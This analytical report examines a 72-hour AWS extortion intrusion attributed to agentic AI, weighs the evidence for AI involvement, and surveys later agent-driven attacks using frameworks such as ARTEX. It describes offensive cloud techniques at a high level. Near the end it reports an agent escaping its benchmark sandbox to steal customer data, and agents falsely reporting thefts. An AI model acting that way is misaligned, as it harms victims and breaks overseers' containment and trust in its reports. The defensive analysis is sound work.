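| Adding rules that block network traffic | Programs keep running but cannot reach one another or the customers | Yes, by deleting the rules |
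| Purging SQS queues | Orders waiting for the warehouse disappear | No, unless another system has a copy of the orders |

In the second action, the intruder set the maximum number of containers to zero. This was more thorough than just stopping them, because a system that automatically adds containers when customers arrive could not have brought any back.

*One Hacker, 72 Hours, and an Extorted AWS Environment* describes the actions as mostly reversible and reports that Sygnia saw them as a show of force. ThaiCERT calls the disruption temporary. Three of the four actions can be reversed, but AWS cannot restore messages purged from a queue. The damage depends on what those messages contained and whether the same information was stored elsewhere. If the shop also records each order in a database, its staff can resend the orders to the warehouse, but a message that existed only in the queue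 is lost. No account specifies which kind the company had. Even the reversible actions can make a company lose sales and working hours.

Undoing an action also does little good while the intruder still has access. An employee might spend an hour finding out why the checkout program won't start, and the intruder could stop it again within seconds. The company's one advantage was that the root user can generally remove a rule that shuts everyone else out of a bucket, and nothing published suggests that the intruder had the root login.

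Express Computer calls this approach "infrastructure-as-leverage" and contrasts it with ransomware, in which criminals typically encrypt the victim's files and demand money for the key. Arete's *AWS Falls Victim to Ransomware* describes such an attack in AWS by a group called Codefinger, which encrypted files in S3 with a feature that lets customers supply their own encryption key. AWS does not keep a copy of that key, so it could not help the victims recover their files.

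Once an intruder has encrypted a victim's files, removing the intruder does not bring them back, but a victim with good backups can restore them and refuse to pay. In the case Sygnia reported, most of the damage had not yet happened. The company still had its files, and the intruder was threatening to disrupt or destroy more. Backups would help only if the intruder could not delete them too. Shutting the intruder out would greatly weaken the extortion, apart from any threat to publish the stolen data. The new users, shells and altered deployment files were therefore essential to the extortion, because they made it hard for the company to be sure that the intruder had gone.

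Paying also gets the victim less than it would in a ransomware attack, where a company can test the key on a few files before sending the money. Here, the victim would get only a promise that the intruder will leave, and would still have to find every way the intruder could return. The accounts conflict on whether this company paid.

An intruder who wants to stay hidden would avoid all four actions, because employees notice when a service stops. No account says whether the company discovered the intrusion before the disruption or because of it.

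### The company's gaps

The attacker combined weaknesses in the applications, AWS accounts, code repositories, pipelines and databases. Fixing any one of them might have slowed the attack, but there was often another route. ThaiCERT's statement that the attacker did not rely on a misconfiguration is misleading. The Secure.com article is closer to the other accounts: it says that no *single* misconfiguration explains the attack.

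Some of the gaps that Sygnia identified let the intruder spread. The victim company managed its secrets badly and left some where someone with a weaker credential could reach them. It had granted overly broad permissions in AWS and in its pipelines. It also had weak identity governance, meaning that it kept poor track of which users, programs and keys existed, what each could do and whether anyone still needed them. Such gaps make an unauthorised key harder to spot.

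According to Elektrine, the company's view of events was also split between its cloud, identity and application systems, and gaps in monitoring delayed both detection and the linking of related events. For example, a new IAM user appears in CloudTrail, a login to the code repository in GitHub's records, and an unusual query in the database's log, if the company keeps one. An employee who sees only one of these events may decide it isn't urgent, but someone who saw all three occur within a few minutes would be much more likely to raise the alarm.

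The company also had no prepared procedures for containment. Stopping an intruder like this can mean disabling a key that the checkout program uses, or halting every software release. Both cost money, and a junior engineer working at night will rarely feel free to do either without permission. Unless managers have decided beforehand who can approve these steps, staff have to find someone with the authority and explain the problem while the attack continues. A twelve-hour delay would have taken up a sixth of this 72-hour intrusion, so it would have mattered more here than in one lasting several weeks.

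None of these gaps is unusual, and a patient intruder without a language model could have used the same ones. The lack of a prepared response is the gap that a faster attacker makes most harmful, because the others would have been there however long the intruder took.

### What is not public

Sygnia did not name the victim, as is usual for firms that do this work for clients. Press accounts describe the victim as a large global company but do not give its country or industry.

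The date of the intrusion is also unknown. The AI Incident Database lists it under 8 July 2026, but that is almost certainly the publication date, since Infosecurity Magazine reported on the case that day. Rankiteo's record gives November 2025, probably through confusion with Sysdig's eight-minute case, which has that date and is described on the same page. The Secure.com article may contain a similar mistake. It mentions nineteen simultaneous tasks, a number that appears in no other account of this intrusion but matches the nineteen identities in Sysdig's case.

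Sygnia's report also omits the application's flaw, the contents of the stolen data and the amount of any ransom demand. Other companies cannot check whether they have the same flaw without knowing what it was. This matters less here than in many cases, because most of the attack depended on what the intruder found after getting in.

Avi Dayan, Sygnia's vice president of incident response, said the attack stood out for how fast the attacker moved after the break-in and how much the attacker did in a short time. But the most important omission from the accounts is an hour-by-hour timeline, and they differ on what the 72 hours cover. Express Computer and Elektrine count from the first access to broad control of the cloud environment, while the AI Incident Database says the whole intrusion lasted 72 hours. Secure.com also includes the extortion in the three days.

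Sysdig's timelines for its own cases are precise to the minute or second, and they show long pauses as well as bursts of activity. The intruder in Sygnia's case may have worked steadily for three days, or may have done most of the damage in a few hours and been idle the rest of the time. A security team that reacted within a day could have prevented much of the harm if the intruder worked steadily, but might have arrived after nearly all of it was done if the activity came in a short burst.

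## How strong is the evidence that AI did the work?

Press accounts tend to reduce Sygnia's report to the claim that a lone attacker used agentic AI to do weeks of work in 72 hours. That claim has four parts: the attacker used AI, the AI was agentic, one person ran the attack, and the work would otherwise have taken weeks. Each part needs its own evidence. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a single script has used AI without running an agentic attack, and a team of five could run an agentic attack together.

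### Traces and inferences

Sygnia's investigators could see what the intruder left in the victim's systems, such as requests in the logs, database queries and scripts. From these they could count keys and compare times. No account suggests that they saw a prompt or watched a model at work, and they named no model. They therefore inferred the use of AI from the traces, and apparently also inferred that the attacker worked alone. The "weeks" are an estimate of how long the same person would have taken to do the same things without AI.

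Sygnia seems to have been fairly careful about attributing the work to AI. Elektrine mentions only an "apparent use of AI" and artifacts that "suggested" AI-assisted or agentic workflows. Sygnia did not announce a fully autonomous attack, although doing so would have served its commercial interest better.

Outsiders have much less evidence than Sygnia did. The accounts of Sygnia's case mostly describe it with adjectives such as "rapid" and "highly parallel". Sysdig published enough times and commands from its own cases for readers to check its reasoning, and in places to disagree with it.

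Elektrine also reports that the timeline did not fit "purely manual operations". That is surely right, but hardly anyone attacks a large cloud account entirely by hand. The evidence has to distinguish AI from a skilled person with good scripts, so for each indicator it helps to ask how often such a person would leave the same trace.

### Four keys in one second

*The 72-Hour Breach* (Callahan, 2026) gives the most precise indicator. Four access keys from four separate accounts made requests from the same internet address, with the same user agent, within a single second. Express Computer describes the same pattern without the numbers.

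Nobody can type that fast, but a short script can send a request with each key in a list. On 3 September 2026, a bulk campaign used a decoy credential run by rud.is (2026) to send 34 AWS requests in one second, checking whether the key could be used to send emails and text messages. AWS allowed one request in each burst, which confirmed that the key was real, and denied the rest. In another decoy experiment, published on longform.social, a program collected a planted AWS key from a settings file, and a second machine used it 28 seconds later. Neither job requires a language model, because the software does the same thing with every key it finds.

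An AI agent is slow because a model has to read each result before it can compose the next request. The agent that AWS recorded on its decoy server averaged about eight seconds per action. Four requests within a second probably came from a script, or from several agents running side by side. A person or a model could have written such a script. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* attributes a later intrusion to AI, but the 56 requests made in 141 milliseconds during that intrusion leave the same uncertainty.

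The pattern does show central control. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes an example in which 100 suspicious requests came from one address with one user agent on one day. It interprets them as automated access by a single actor, because a key that had leaked widely would normally be used from many addresses. By the same reasoning, somebody in Sygnia's case had gathered all four keys in one place.

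Speed in general is weak evidence for the same reason. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, points out that WannaCry spread by itself from computer to computer and that several other self-spreading attacks appeared that year. All of this happened before language models could write useful attack code. The essay objects to security vendors who present machine speed as a product of AI.

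Signs that the intruder adapted are stronger evidence of AI than signs of speed. The WannaCry worm was also fast, but it did much the same thing on every computer it reached. The intruder in Sygnia's case encountered buckets, databases and pipelines that one company had set up in its own way, and nobody writing a worm could have known beforehand what it would find there.

### Queries and scripts made for this company

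The hundreds of distinct database queries that Rankiteo reports could be a sign of adaptation, but they could also come from a simple script that lists a database's tables and runs the same two queries on each. For 150 tables, that script would produce 300 differently worded queries without any reasoning. A person could also type 300 queries in three eight-hour working days, at a rate of 12 or 13 an hour.

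The number would be stronger evidence if the queries built on one another. For example, the intruder might have found a customer table containing an unusual internal name for a payment system, then searched the other databases for that name. A fixed script would not do that. An investigator with the database logs could look for such links, but no published account mentions any.

Sygnia also found scripts that the attacker had apparently generated on the spot for this environment. Custom scripts are normal in serious intrusions, so how soon they appeared matters more. If the intruder discovered an in-house ordering system at 14:00 and ran a working script against it at 14:03, a person is unlikely to have written the script without a model. If the script appeared the next morning, a competent programmer could easily have written it overnight. No published account gives the time between finding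 a system and running a script against it. Shivam, in *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*, could cite JADEPUFFER's 31-second login repair as the clearest evidence that no human was involved, but the accounts of Sygnia's case contain nothing as specific.

The text of a script can also indicate that AI wrote it. AWS found several signs of this in a reconnaissance tool from another campaign, in which the attacker entered company networks through their remote-access systems. The tool had comments that only repeated the names of the functions below them, and its author had taken more care over formatting than over how well it worked. It parsed structured data crudely and failed on unusual cases. Invented details, like the fake account numbers in Sysdig's November case, are stronger evidence. If Sygnia found any such evidence, the published accounts don't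 include it.

Proof that a model wrote a script would establish only the first of the four claims. Programmers widely used AI coding tools by July 2026, and the attacker could have asked a model for the script, read it, corrected it and run it by hand, in which case the attack would be AI-assisted but not agentic.

There is a related tension in Express Computer's account, where the attacker ran through broad checklists of cloud techniques again and again but fitted each action to whatever had just turned up. Scripts are ideal for a checklist. It is the fitting that suggests a model, and a decoy study shows how quickly one can do it. According to Faisal, AWS offered an intruding agent a set of made-up tools, and within 348 milliseconds of reading their descriptions the agent had picked out the one that returned cloud credentials. (A script that searched the descriptions for the word "credentials"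 might have managed it as well, so even this is not a perfect test.)

### Reports and a memory for keys

Elektrine lists structured, formatted reports among the artifacts. Language models tend to produce neat summaries with headings, and such files have a practical use in an agentic attack. The framework in the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, stored Claude's results and used them to set the next jobs. But security testing tools also write reports automatically, and a criminal group may keep tidy notes for its members.

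The formatted reports are stronger evidence of AI if the attacker worked alone. A lone attacker three days into an extortion has little reason to write them, while an AI agent needs some record of what it has found. If several people took part, the reports would be unremarkable, because the attackers could have written them for each other.

According to Express Computer, the attacker also kept track of many identities and their permissions, and moved easily between them. The article calls this "operational memory". A log can show only that the intruder kept using a suitable key for each job. The intruder could have done that with a spreadsheet, or with an ordinary program that stores many cloud logins under separate names.

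Failed requests could help show whether AI did the work. A person switching among thirty keys will sometimes use the wrong one, and AWS will refuse the request and record an error. Very few such errors would suggest that software kept track of the keys, though quite simple software could do that. It would be better evidence of an AI agent if each refusal led within seconds to a sensible attempt with another key. Sygnia may have looked at this, but no account of the intrusion gives an error rate.

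Some artifacts also described the work as a "pentest" or "red team" exercise. This is weak evidence that AI did it, because human security testers use the same terms and intruders often use testers' tools.

### What the indicators add up to

Invented numbers can show how these indicators combine. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, an investigator gives three explanations the same chance, one in three: a person used only ordinary scripts, a person had a model write the scripts, or an agent chose the steps.

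Suppose also that simultaneous requests with several keys occur in 70% of attacks with ordinary scripts and in 80% of attacks with model-written scripts or run by an agent. Suppose that fast tailoring to unfamiliar systems occurs in 20% of attacks with ordinary scripts, 70% of those with model-written scripts and 80% of those run by an agent. The investigator multiplies the chance of each explanation by how often it would produce the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

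| Explanation | At the start | After the simultaneous requests | After the fast tailoring as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scripts | 33% | 30% | 10% |
| Scripts written by a model | 33% | 35% | 42% |
| An agent choosing the steps | 33% | 35% | 48% |

The simultaneous requests raise the chance that AI played some part only from 67% to 70%, because all three kinds of attack produce them about equally often. The fast tailoring raises it to 90%, but an agent remains only slightly more likely than a person with model-written scripts, since either would adapt quickly. On these numbers, the investigator could be fairly confident that the attacker used AI but would be close to guessing whether the attack was agentic.

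The result also depends on the starting probabilities. An investigator who initially gave ordinary scripts a 60% chance and the other two explanations 20% each would end up with a 74% chance that AI was involved in some form. Those starting probabilities would be sceptical for mid-2026, because attackers had been using models to write code for more than a year.

The indicators also overlap, so a long list of them can look like stronger evidence than it is. For example, scripts made for this environment and rapid adaptation to it are largely the same fact. If the investigator counted this tailoring twice, the estimated chance that AI did the work would rise from 90% to 97% without any new evidence.

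The percentages are only illustrations, and nobody has measured how often real attacks leave these traces. Still, fast tailoring seems to be Sygnia's best evidence, followed by the reports, while the simultaneous keys, though the easiest to picture and quote, seem to be very weak evidence that AI did the work.

### Two baselines: Storm-2949 and older scripts

Microsoft investigated a comparable break-in on Azure, its own cloud, by a group it calls Storm-2949. The attackers tricked employees, including IT staff and senior managers, into approving password resets, then took over their accounts. A custom script searched the victim's directory for users whose names or roles suggested broad access. The attackers tried to add a lasting credential but lacked permission, so they used the same trick to capture three more accounts.

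The attackers' main target was a web application with sensitive data. When they could not get into it, they broke into several smaller applications around it, which did not hold what they wanted. They then turned to Key Vault, Azure's equivalent of AWS Secrets Manager. In four minutes they changed one vault's access permissions and read dozens of secrets, probably including the login for the main target.

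At about the same time, the attackers opened a database server's firewall, logged in with stolen credentials and later deleted the firewall rules they had changed. Another custom script copied large amounts of data out of the storage accounts over several days. They were also working on the company's virtual machines, where they created an administrator account and installed a remote-control program.

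Much of what Sygnia lists also appears in Microsoft's account of Storm-2949. The group wrote custom scripts, worked on several fronts at once, used many identities and changed plans after each failure. Microsoft calls the attack "methodical, sophisticated, and multi-layered" and does not mention AI. That doesn't prove the group used none, and by 2026 it would be rash to assume so. Still, Microsoft's investigators evidently did not think that parallel work and custom scripts needed a special explanation.

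Unlike Sygnia, Microsoft does not mention formatted reports, a burst of several keys within a second, or a move into code repositories or pipelines. Copying the data alone took several days in Microsoft's case, about as long as the whole Sygnia intrusion by some accounts. On this comparison, Sygnia's intruder did more in the same time, which needs some explanation, whether AI, better preparation or more people.

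The automated search that Datadog Security Labs described in June 2024 is a cleaner baseline, because AI agents could do far less then. So at least the first round of searching in Sygnia's case could have been done with methods available in 2024. But Datadog mostly saw secrets being listed rather than used, and an AI model would help most with using them.

### One person or several

The claim that the attacker acted alone comes from Sygnia itself, whose press release uses the phrase "lone threat actor". Infosecurity Magazine repeated the phrase on the day of publication. No account explains how Sygnia reached this conclusion.

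A shared address and user agent suggest one operation, but a group can easily work through one server, and "actor" in threat reports often means a group. Better evidence of a lone attacker might be extortion messages that all read as if one person wrote them, or a daily gap in the decisions that only a human would make. Sygnia may have such evidence, and no account mentions signs of a second person.

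This reasoning may be circular. The amount of work suggests AI if one person is assumed to have done it all, and that assumption is believable if AI did most of the work. Three people with good scripts who slept in shifts could have done as much work at the same pace without AI, and they would also have had a use for the reports.

### From weeks to 72 hours

No published account explains how Sygnia reached its estimate of "weeks". *One Hacker, 72 Hours, and an Extorted AWS Environment* presents it as the researchers' judgement of how long such work normally takes, and ThaiCERT specifies several weeks for one person. The estimate is not a measurement, though investigators who have reconstructed many intrusions are well placed to make it.

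Working hours could explain some of the gap. Seventy-two hours of continuous activity equal nine eight-hour working days, so a person working at the same pace, with nights and weekends off, would need about a week and a half. Software that runs through the night would avoid that delay whether or not it contains a language model. This explanation holds only if the activity was continuous, which is unknown.

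Other intrusions show that three days was not extraordinary for at least part of the work. UNC6426 took over an AWS account in the same time with little help from a model. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Unit 42 figures in which the average time attackers took to get data out fell from nine days in 2021 to about two days in 2024. In many cases it took less than an hour. If the three days in Sygnia's case are comparable to these figures, the average attacker in 2024 was already faster than Sygnia's intruder.

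Unit 42's times probably aren't comparable with the time in Sygnia's case. Unit 42 stops measuring once the data has left, so an attacker who copies one database and disappears will have a very short time. The intruder in Sygnia's case also planted several ways to return, reached the code repositories and pipelines, and interrupted services. The same caution applies to the average from CrowdStrike, another security firm, because it covers only the first step of a long attack, the move from the first system to a second one. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions* (2026) reports that this average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025.

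These figures make "weeks" plausible for one person who does everything by hand, but doubtful for a prepared group with its own tools. Attackers were getting faster for years before AI agents could do much of the work, so some of the speed in any 2026 case probably has causes other than AI.

Another vendor made nearly the same claim that month. Sophos' *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) said that attackers were using AI to cut their work "from weeks to days". John Peterson of Sophos added that attackers still have to get in, move around and carry data out in ways that defenders can observe, but that "the clock" has changed. This agrees with Sygnia's description. But Sophos also sells security products, and the shared phrasing doesn't show that each vendor measured the change independently.

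*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, May 2026) proposes an "Agentic Attack Compression Model", where compression means any reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that an attacker needs for a step of an intrusion. The paper does not measure these reductions, although Callahan writes that it "quantifies" them. It draws on government assessments, company reports and academic experiments, and Koch describes it as "a bounded evidence synthesis rather than an empirical benchmark".

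The numbers in the paper come from those sources, including a 34% rise in attacks that exploit software flaws and an 81% share of hands-on intrusions that involved no malware. Neither figure compares attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. The passage on what happens after a break-in, which is the part that would apply to Sygnia's case, cites no source. In it, Koch says that agents can help an intruder summarise files, find routes to wider permissions and choose next steps, but that complex attacks still depend on the operator's judgement. The model is a reasonable description of how AI could save an attacker time, but it doesn't support any particular figure.

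The estimate matters less to a company under attack. Avi Dayan of Sygnia told the news site Dark Reading that, tactically, it makes no difference whether AI wrote a command. The victim has to stop it either way. The estimate matters more to companies deciding how much to change, because if good scripts could already do this in three days, those companies should have been ready years ago.

### How the story changed in the retelling

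The differences between the accounts appeared almost at once.

| Account | How it describes the AI | What it reports about the extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Infosecurity Magazine, 8 July | "Agentic AI" in the headline | Extortion was the goal |
| *One Hacker, 72 Hours, and an Extorted AWS Environment*, 9 July | An "AI-assisted" attack with agentic workflows | The victim paid |
| ThaiCERT, 10 July | AI-driven automation | An attempt |
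| OODA Loop, the same week | Agentic workflows | The attacker did "successfully extort the victim" |
| Callahan, 30 July | Agentic AI, and the first case of its kind | Nothing about a payment |

Sygnia's phrase was "AI-assisted or agentic workflows", but on the first day Infosecurity Magazine's headline kept only the second half and dropped the uncertainty. By the next day, *One Hacker, 72 Hours, and an Extorted AWS Environment* described the AI as making on-the-fly decisions in an unfamiliar cloud. Its publisher, Secure.com, ends the article with a description of its own automated product. The AI Incident Database instead added hedges such as "apparently" and "purportedly". Its wording fits the evidence best, because the indicators make some use of AI likely but don't show whether a model chose the steps.

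Callahan's broader claim, that this was the first publicly detailed case of AI speeding up an attack, is wrong. Anthropic had described the GTG-1002 campaign in November 2025, and Brucato and Clark published their account of an AI-assisted AWS intrusion on 3 February 2026, five months before Sygnia's report. Sysdig had also claimed a first, for JADEPUFFER, a week before Sygnia's report. Callahan's narrower claim is that no earlier report showed a lone attacker using agentic AI to do several weeks of work in AWS in about 72 hours. Nobody can confirm this, because it depends on the attack having been agentic, one person having run it, and the work otherwise taking weeks.

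It is unclear whether the victim paid. Three of the accounts that seem to disagree rely at least partly on the same Dark Reading story. ThaiCERT names it as its source, OODA Loop seems to repeat its opening, and the Secure.com article cites Dayan's remarks to Dark Reading. A phrase like "successfully extort" would normally mean that the victim paid, and the Secure.com writer may have read it that way. ThaiCERT's writer, working from the same story, described only an attempt and the pressure to pay.

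Express Computer and Elektrine both summarise Sygnia's findings at some length, but neither mentions a payment. The AI Incident Database doesn't mention one either, and refers to the disruption only as leverage for extortion. An investigator may well leave a client's payment out of a public report, so these omissions don't rule one out. But the only account that plainly says the victim paid is a vendor's article that gives no amount, date or source for the payment, and that also seems to include a detail from a different intrusion.

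Direct evidence about the AI is also missing. It would have to come from someone who observed the model being used, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 campaign. No AI company has publicly linked its users' activity to Sygnia's case, and the attacker has made no known statement about it.

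## Similar intrusions reported from August to December 2026

Investigators of several later intrusions obtained direct evidence of AI use, which Sygnia's case lacks. One extortionist told them about the AI tools used in the attack, and other attackers left their agents' control panels open to anyone on the internet. By December there was little doubt that agents could do the sort of work Sygnia had described in July. Their speed is harder to determine because investigators timed the intrusions from very different starting points to very different endpoints.

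### Under ten hours, and an 80-page audit

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, which was online by September 2026, describes an extortion attack that has much in common with Sygnia's case. The attacker got in through a public API, and an AI agent mapped the company's internal services. Other agents searched the code repositories for tokens and passwords. The attacker used these to enter the system where the company kept its secrets and took administrator credentials.

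The attacker then misused the company's code automation to extract cloud access keys, and used the keys to run AI models for further parts of the attack at the victim's expense. In other intrusions, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has seen fraudulent charges for AI use pass $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

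The operation took less than ten hours and used more than 50 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The attacker set up ways to regain access through five kinds of places, including cloud identities, container settings and pipelines. Unit 42 thinks agents make it easier to maintain and test so many access routes at once.

The attacker tried to plant back doors in the files that describe the company's cloud servers and permissions, so that the company would install them itself. This step failed because the repository had branch protection, a rule that blocks changes to the main version of the code until they pass certain checks, usually a colleague's approval. But the intruder in the Sygnia case did manage to alter deployment files.

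Unit 42's evidence for AI use includes the attacker's statement during negotiations that the attack had used frontier models (the most capable available) and agent frameworks built for attacks. The attacker had a reason to exaggerate, since a victim who believes AI agents are inside the network may pay sooner. But Unit 42 also observed parallel calls to several models and structured text files that agents used to pass information to one another. It attributed some scripts to AI because of how their user interfaces looked.

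The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page technical audit of the company's security, listing dozens of weaknesses that the attack had exploited, and left it for the victim. A person is unlikely to write that much during a ten-hour break-in. The audit and the agents' text files make it seem more likely than it did in July that a model wrote the formatted reports in Sygnia's case.

Unit 42 calls the breach autonomous but also writes that the person set the objectives and made the important decisions, so the attack was agentic under the definitions given earlier.

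Unit 42 compares the result to a joint effort by several red teams, the specialists companies hire to attack them as a test. It says people would need about two weeks, which, like Sygnia's "weeks", is an estimate. If the testers worked ten eight-hour days, the agents were about eight times faster. Counting all 336 hours in two weeks would make the agents more than 30 times faster, but would include time when the testers weren't working.

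### Six hours from somebody else's cloud

The mass theft of logins that Google reported in September, which Mandiant investigated, took place between April and June 2026, so it was probably over before Sygnia published its report. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money first took over one organisation's cloud. From there the attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run the campaign against other organisations in under six hours.

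The agents looked for vulnerable systems, fixed faults as they came up and switched internet addresses, all without human help. Because the traffic came from a legitimate company's cloud, the targets had less reason to block it.

The six hours include the time spent making the tools, unlike the other durations in these reports. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people had built the framework beforehand. The intruder in Sygnia's report may also have prepared for weeks before the 72 hours began.

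Google also found an unprotected server where a criminal framework called Recon sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. The intruder in the case Sygnia reported also began with a stolen secret.

### ARTEX, a framework anyone could download

On 26 July 2026, less than three weeks after Sygnia's report, a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free framework for authorised security tests. It connects language models from outside providers to ordinary security tools and has no model of its own. The operator names a target, and a model turns the task into objectives that it can later check. Planning agents choose the steps, working agents carry them out, and a reporting agent writes up the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

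According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, ARTEX also keeps two linked records, one of the target's systems and one of the goals, steps and flaws found so far. These records are a ready-made version of the "operational memory" that Express Computer described in Sygnia's case. The intruder in that case cannot have used the published version of ARTEX, which did not exist yet, but similar frameworks already existed.

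Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks. On 7 October CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to break into a South Korean finance company. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably one person in China, which makes Sygnia's report of a lone attacker easier to believe. The FBI later said that data on about 67,000 people had leaked from South Korean financial institutions, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

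Autumn-27 denied any part in the attacks and withdrew the code, but other users had already made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

At the end of October, Google and Mandiant published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), based on intrusions they had investigated since late August. The Japanese technology site @IT summarises the findings in *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*. In one campaign, attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access in the victim's systems, and the fastest case took 15 minutes. ARTEX generated 27 log events in 23 seconds while checking what a stolen identity could do in AWS.

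The agents also made mistakes. Several apparently overwrote each other's work on one server and had to redo it, as happened in Unit 42's own test when agents worked without a supervisor. In another case, the attackers used a company's notification system to send a test email to more than 1,300 employees, which could have alerted the company to the intrusion. Missing permissions stopped some of the attacks in the cloud, and security software on the victims' machines stopped others from spreading.

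The campaign Google reported overlaps with the activity of a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to the Chinese state. In one of the group's attacks, Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins, up to 2,900 a minute, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The group gained privileged access less than three hours after it began attacking the target. In a separate case, an AI agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to taking data from Azure Key Vault in five minutes.

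People still steered some of these attacks. CrowdStrike found that VAPOR PANDA, another China-linked group, used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days while an operator gave instructions in Mandarin. It confirmed that the group was active inside nine of them. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) during a single intrusion.

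### The view from the attackers' side

Many operators secured ARTEX poorly. The Israeli security firm Check Point found ten installations that exposed their entire databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. Only Anthropic had published a comparable inside view of an attack, in the GTG-1002 case.

In one of these databases, a campaign to steal cryptocurrency had 292 objectives and produced 400,791 agent messages, or almost 1,400 per objective. The operator gave no instructions after setting the initial goals, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). In other cases, operators mostly checked progress and occasionally changed priorities.

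The campaign earned nothing. The agents found serious weaknesses, but they sometimes took a program's routine success message as proof that they had stolen money. The GTG-1002 operators had checked Claude's reports, but nobody checked the agents' reports in this campaign, so the agents could keep reporting thefts that had never happened.

Between 3 October and 5 November, some of Amazon's decoy servers posed as services that offer AI models. ARTEX agents sent them requests that contained the records of the agents' own campaigns. In the largest campaign, attackers used stolen keys to pay for AI models, which then searched for more keys.

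An agent can carry out an intrusion without a criminal operator. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, confirmed in November that an agent had broken into one of its internal sales applications and taken customer data. A security researcher had been running ARTEX on benchmark tests when the agent got out of its isolated environment. The researcher deleted the data.

Whether anyone has carried out a fully autonomous attack depends on which steps have to be automatic. Google had seen no such attack by September. In November it reported its first, in which a framework on an exposed server compared web applications before and after a security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it with no person involved. This automation covered the break-in but not what the attacker does afterwards. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks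 within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The cryptocurrency campaign arguably already met the definition given earlier, because that definition doesn't require the attack to succeed.

### Pipelines, access keys and the word "pentest"

Wiz, a Google-owned cloud security firm, tracked about a dozen campaigns that autumn. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes one that Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester and connects, with varying confidence, to more than a dozen organisations. Most of the attempts described in the paper failed. In one that succeeded, the attacker used stolen credentials to enter a company's private code repositories, then abused the trust between the company's pipeline and its cloud, as UNC6426 had done in 2025, and copied the secrets that the pipeline could read. Meanwhile,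 the attacker used a token from one application to collect the credentials of other programs on the same machine, and eventually gained full control of the company's container system.

The agents labelled their own work by putting words such as "pentest" and "recon" into user names and user-agent strings, and by numbering their tasks. Sygnia also found such labels, which are now somewhat stronger evidence of AI use because investigators have seen agents add them routinely.

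The internet addresses point to no such habit. ARTEX-Harvester used a new address for almost every request, including more than 220 addresses against a single target, whereas the intruder in Sygnia's report used four keys from one address. An operator can set up either pattern with or without AI.

The security company Barracuda suffered an intrusion that began much like the one Sygnia reported. Barracuda published its own account, *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026), on 11 November. *Hackers accessed Barracuda's cloud* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the intruder got in with a cloud access key that Barracuda had issued to an outside AI provider. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* adds that the key was no longer in use and that the intruder compromised about ten cloud accounts before Barracuda noticed. *Barracuda Hacked Amid Surge in Artex-Powered Cyberattacks* (Arghire, 2026) attributes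 the attack to ARTEX. As in Sygnia's case, the intruder used one key to reach much of the company's cloud, this time in under two days.

### Sixteen days, most of them silent

Identifying the tool used in an intrusion does not show who made the decisions. One example is an intrusion through CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework that combines agents with ordinary attack tools. In November, Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructed the intrusion from CloudTrail logs. Between 30 September and 16 October 2026, one server used the stolen credentials of eight AWS identities in four accounts.

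Elastic is highly confident that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, because internet scans had found the tool's control panel on that server the day before the first alert. It calls the attack AI-assisted because of the tool and the speed, but cannot show that a model chose the steps, according to Cybersecurity360's *Intrusione CyberStrikeAI su AWS*. Someone could use only the non-AI tools in such a framework.

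The 56 requests in the title were for the start-up scripts of 56 servers. Nobody has confirmed what those scripts contained, but companies often leave passwords in such scripts, so Elastic advises treating everything in them as exposed.

The server was inactive for two weeks after 2 October, then became active again. Elastic doesn't know why. The attacker may have been waiting for attention to fade, been busy elsewhere, or come back only to check that the credentials still worked. Elastic thinks the pause did more damage than the burst of activity before it. Its software raised 78 alerts, 65 of them on the first day. None was above medium severity, and they made sense only when viewed together. A system that links only alerts from the same day or week would have treated the return as a separate minor event.

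### A person at the keyboard, and perhaps a model for the retries

Criminals who use the 3AM ransomware attacked a British school group in September 2026, and the Romanian security firm Bitdefender investigated. The attackers connected the separate user directories of several schools, so an account from one school could log in at another. Such connections are difficult to set up, and one wrong detail prevents them from working. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* calls the attack a hybrid of human and agent.

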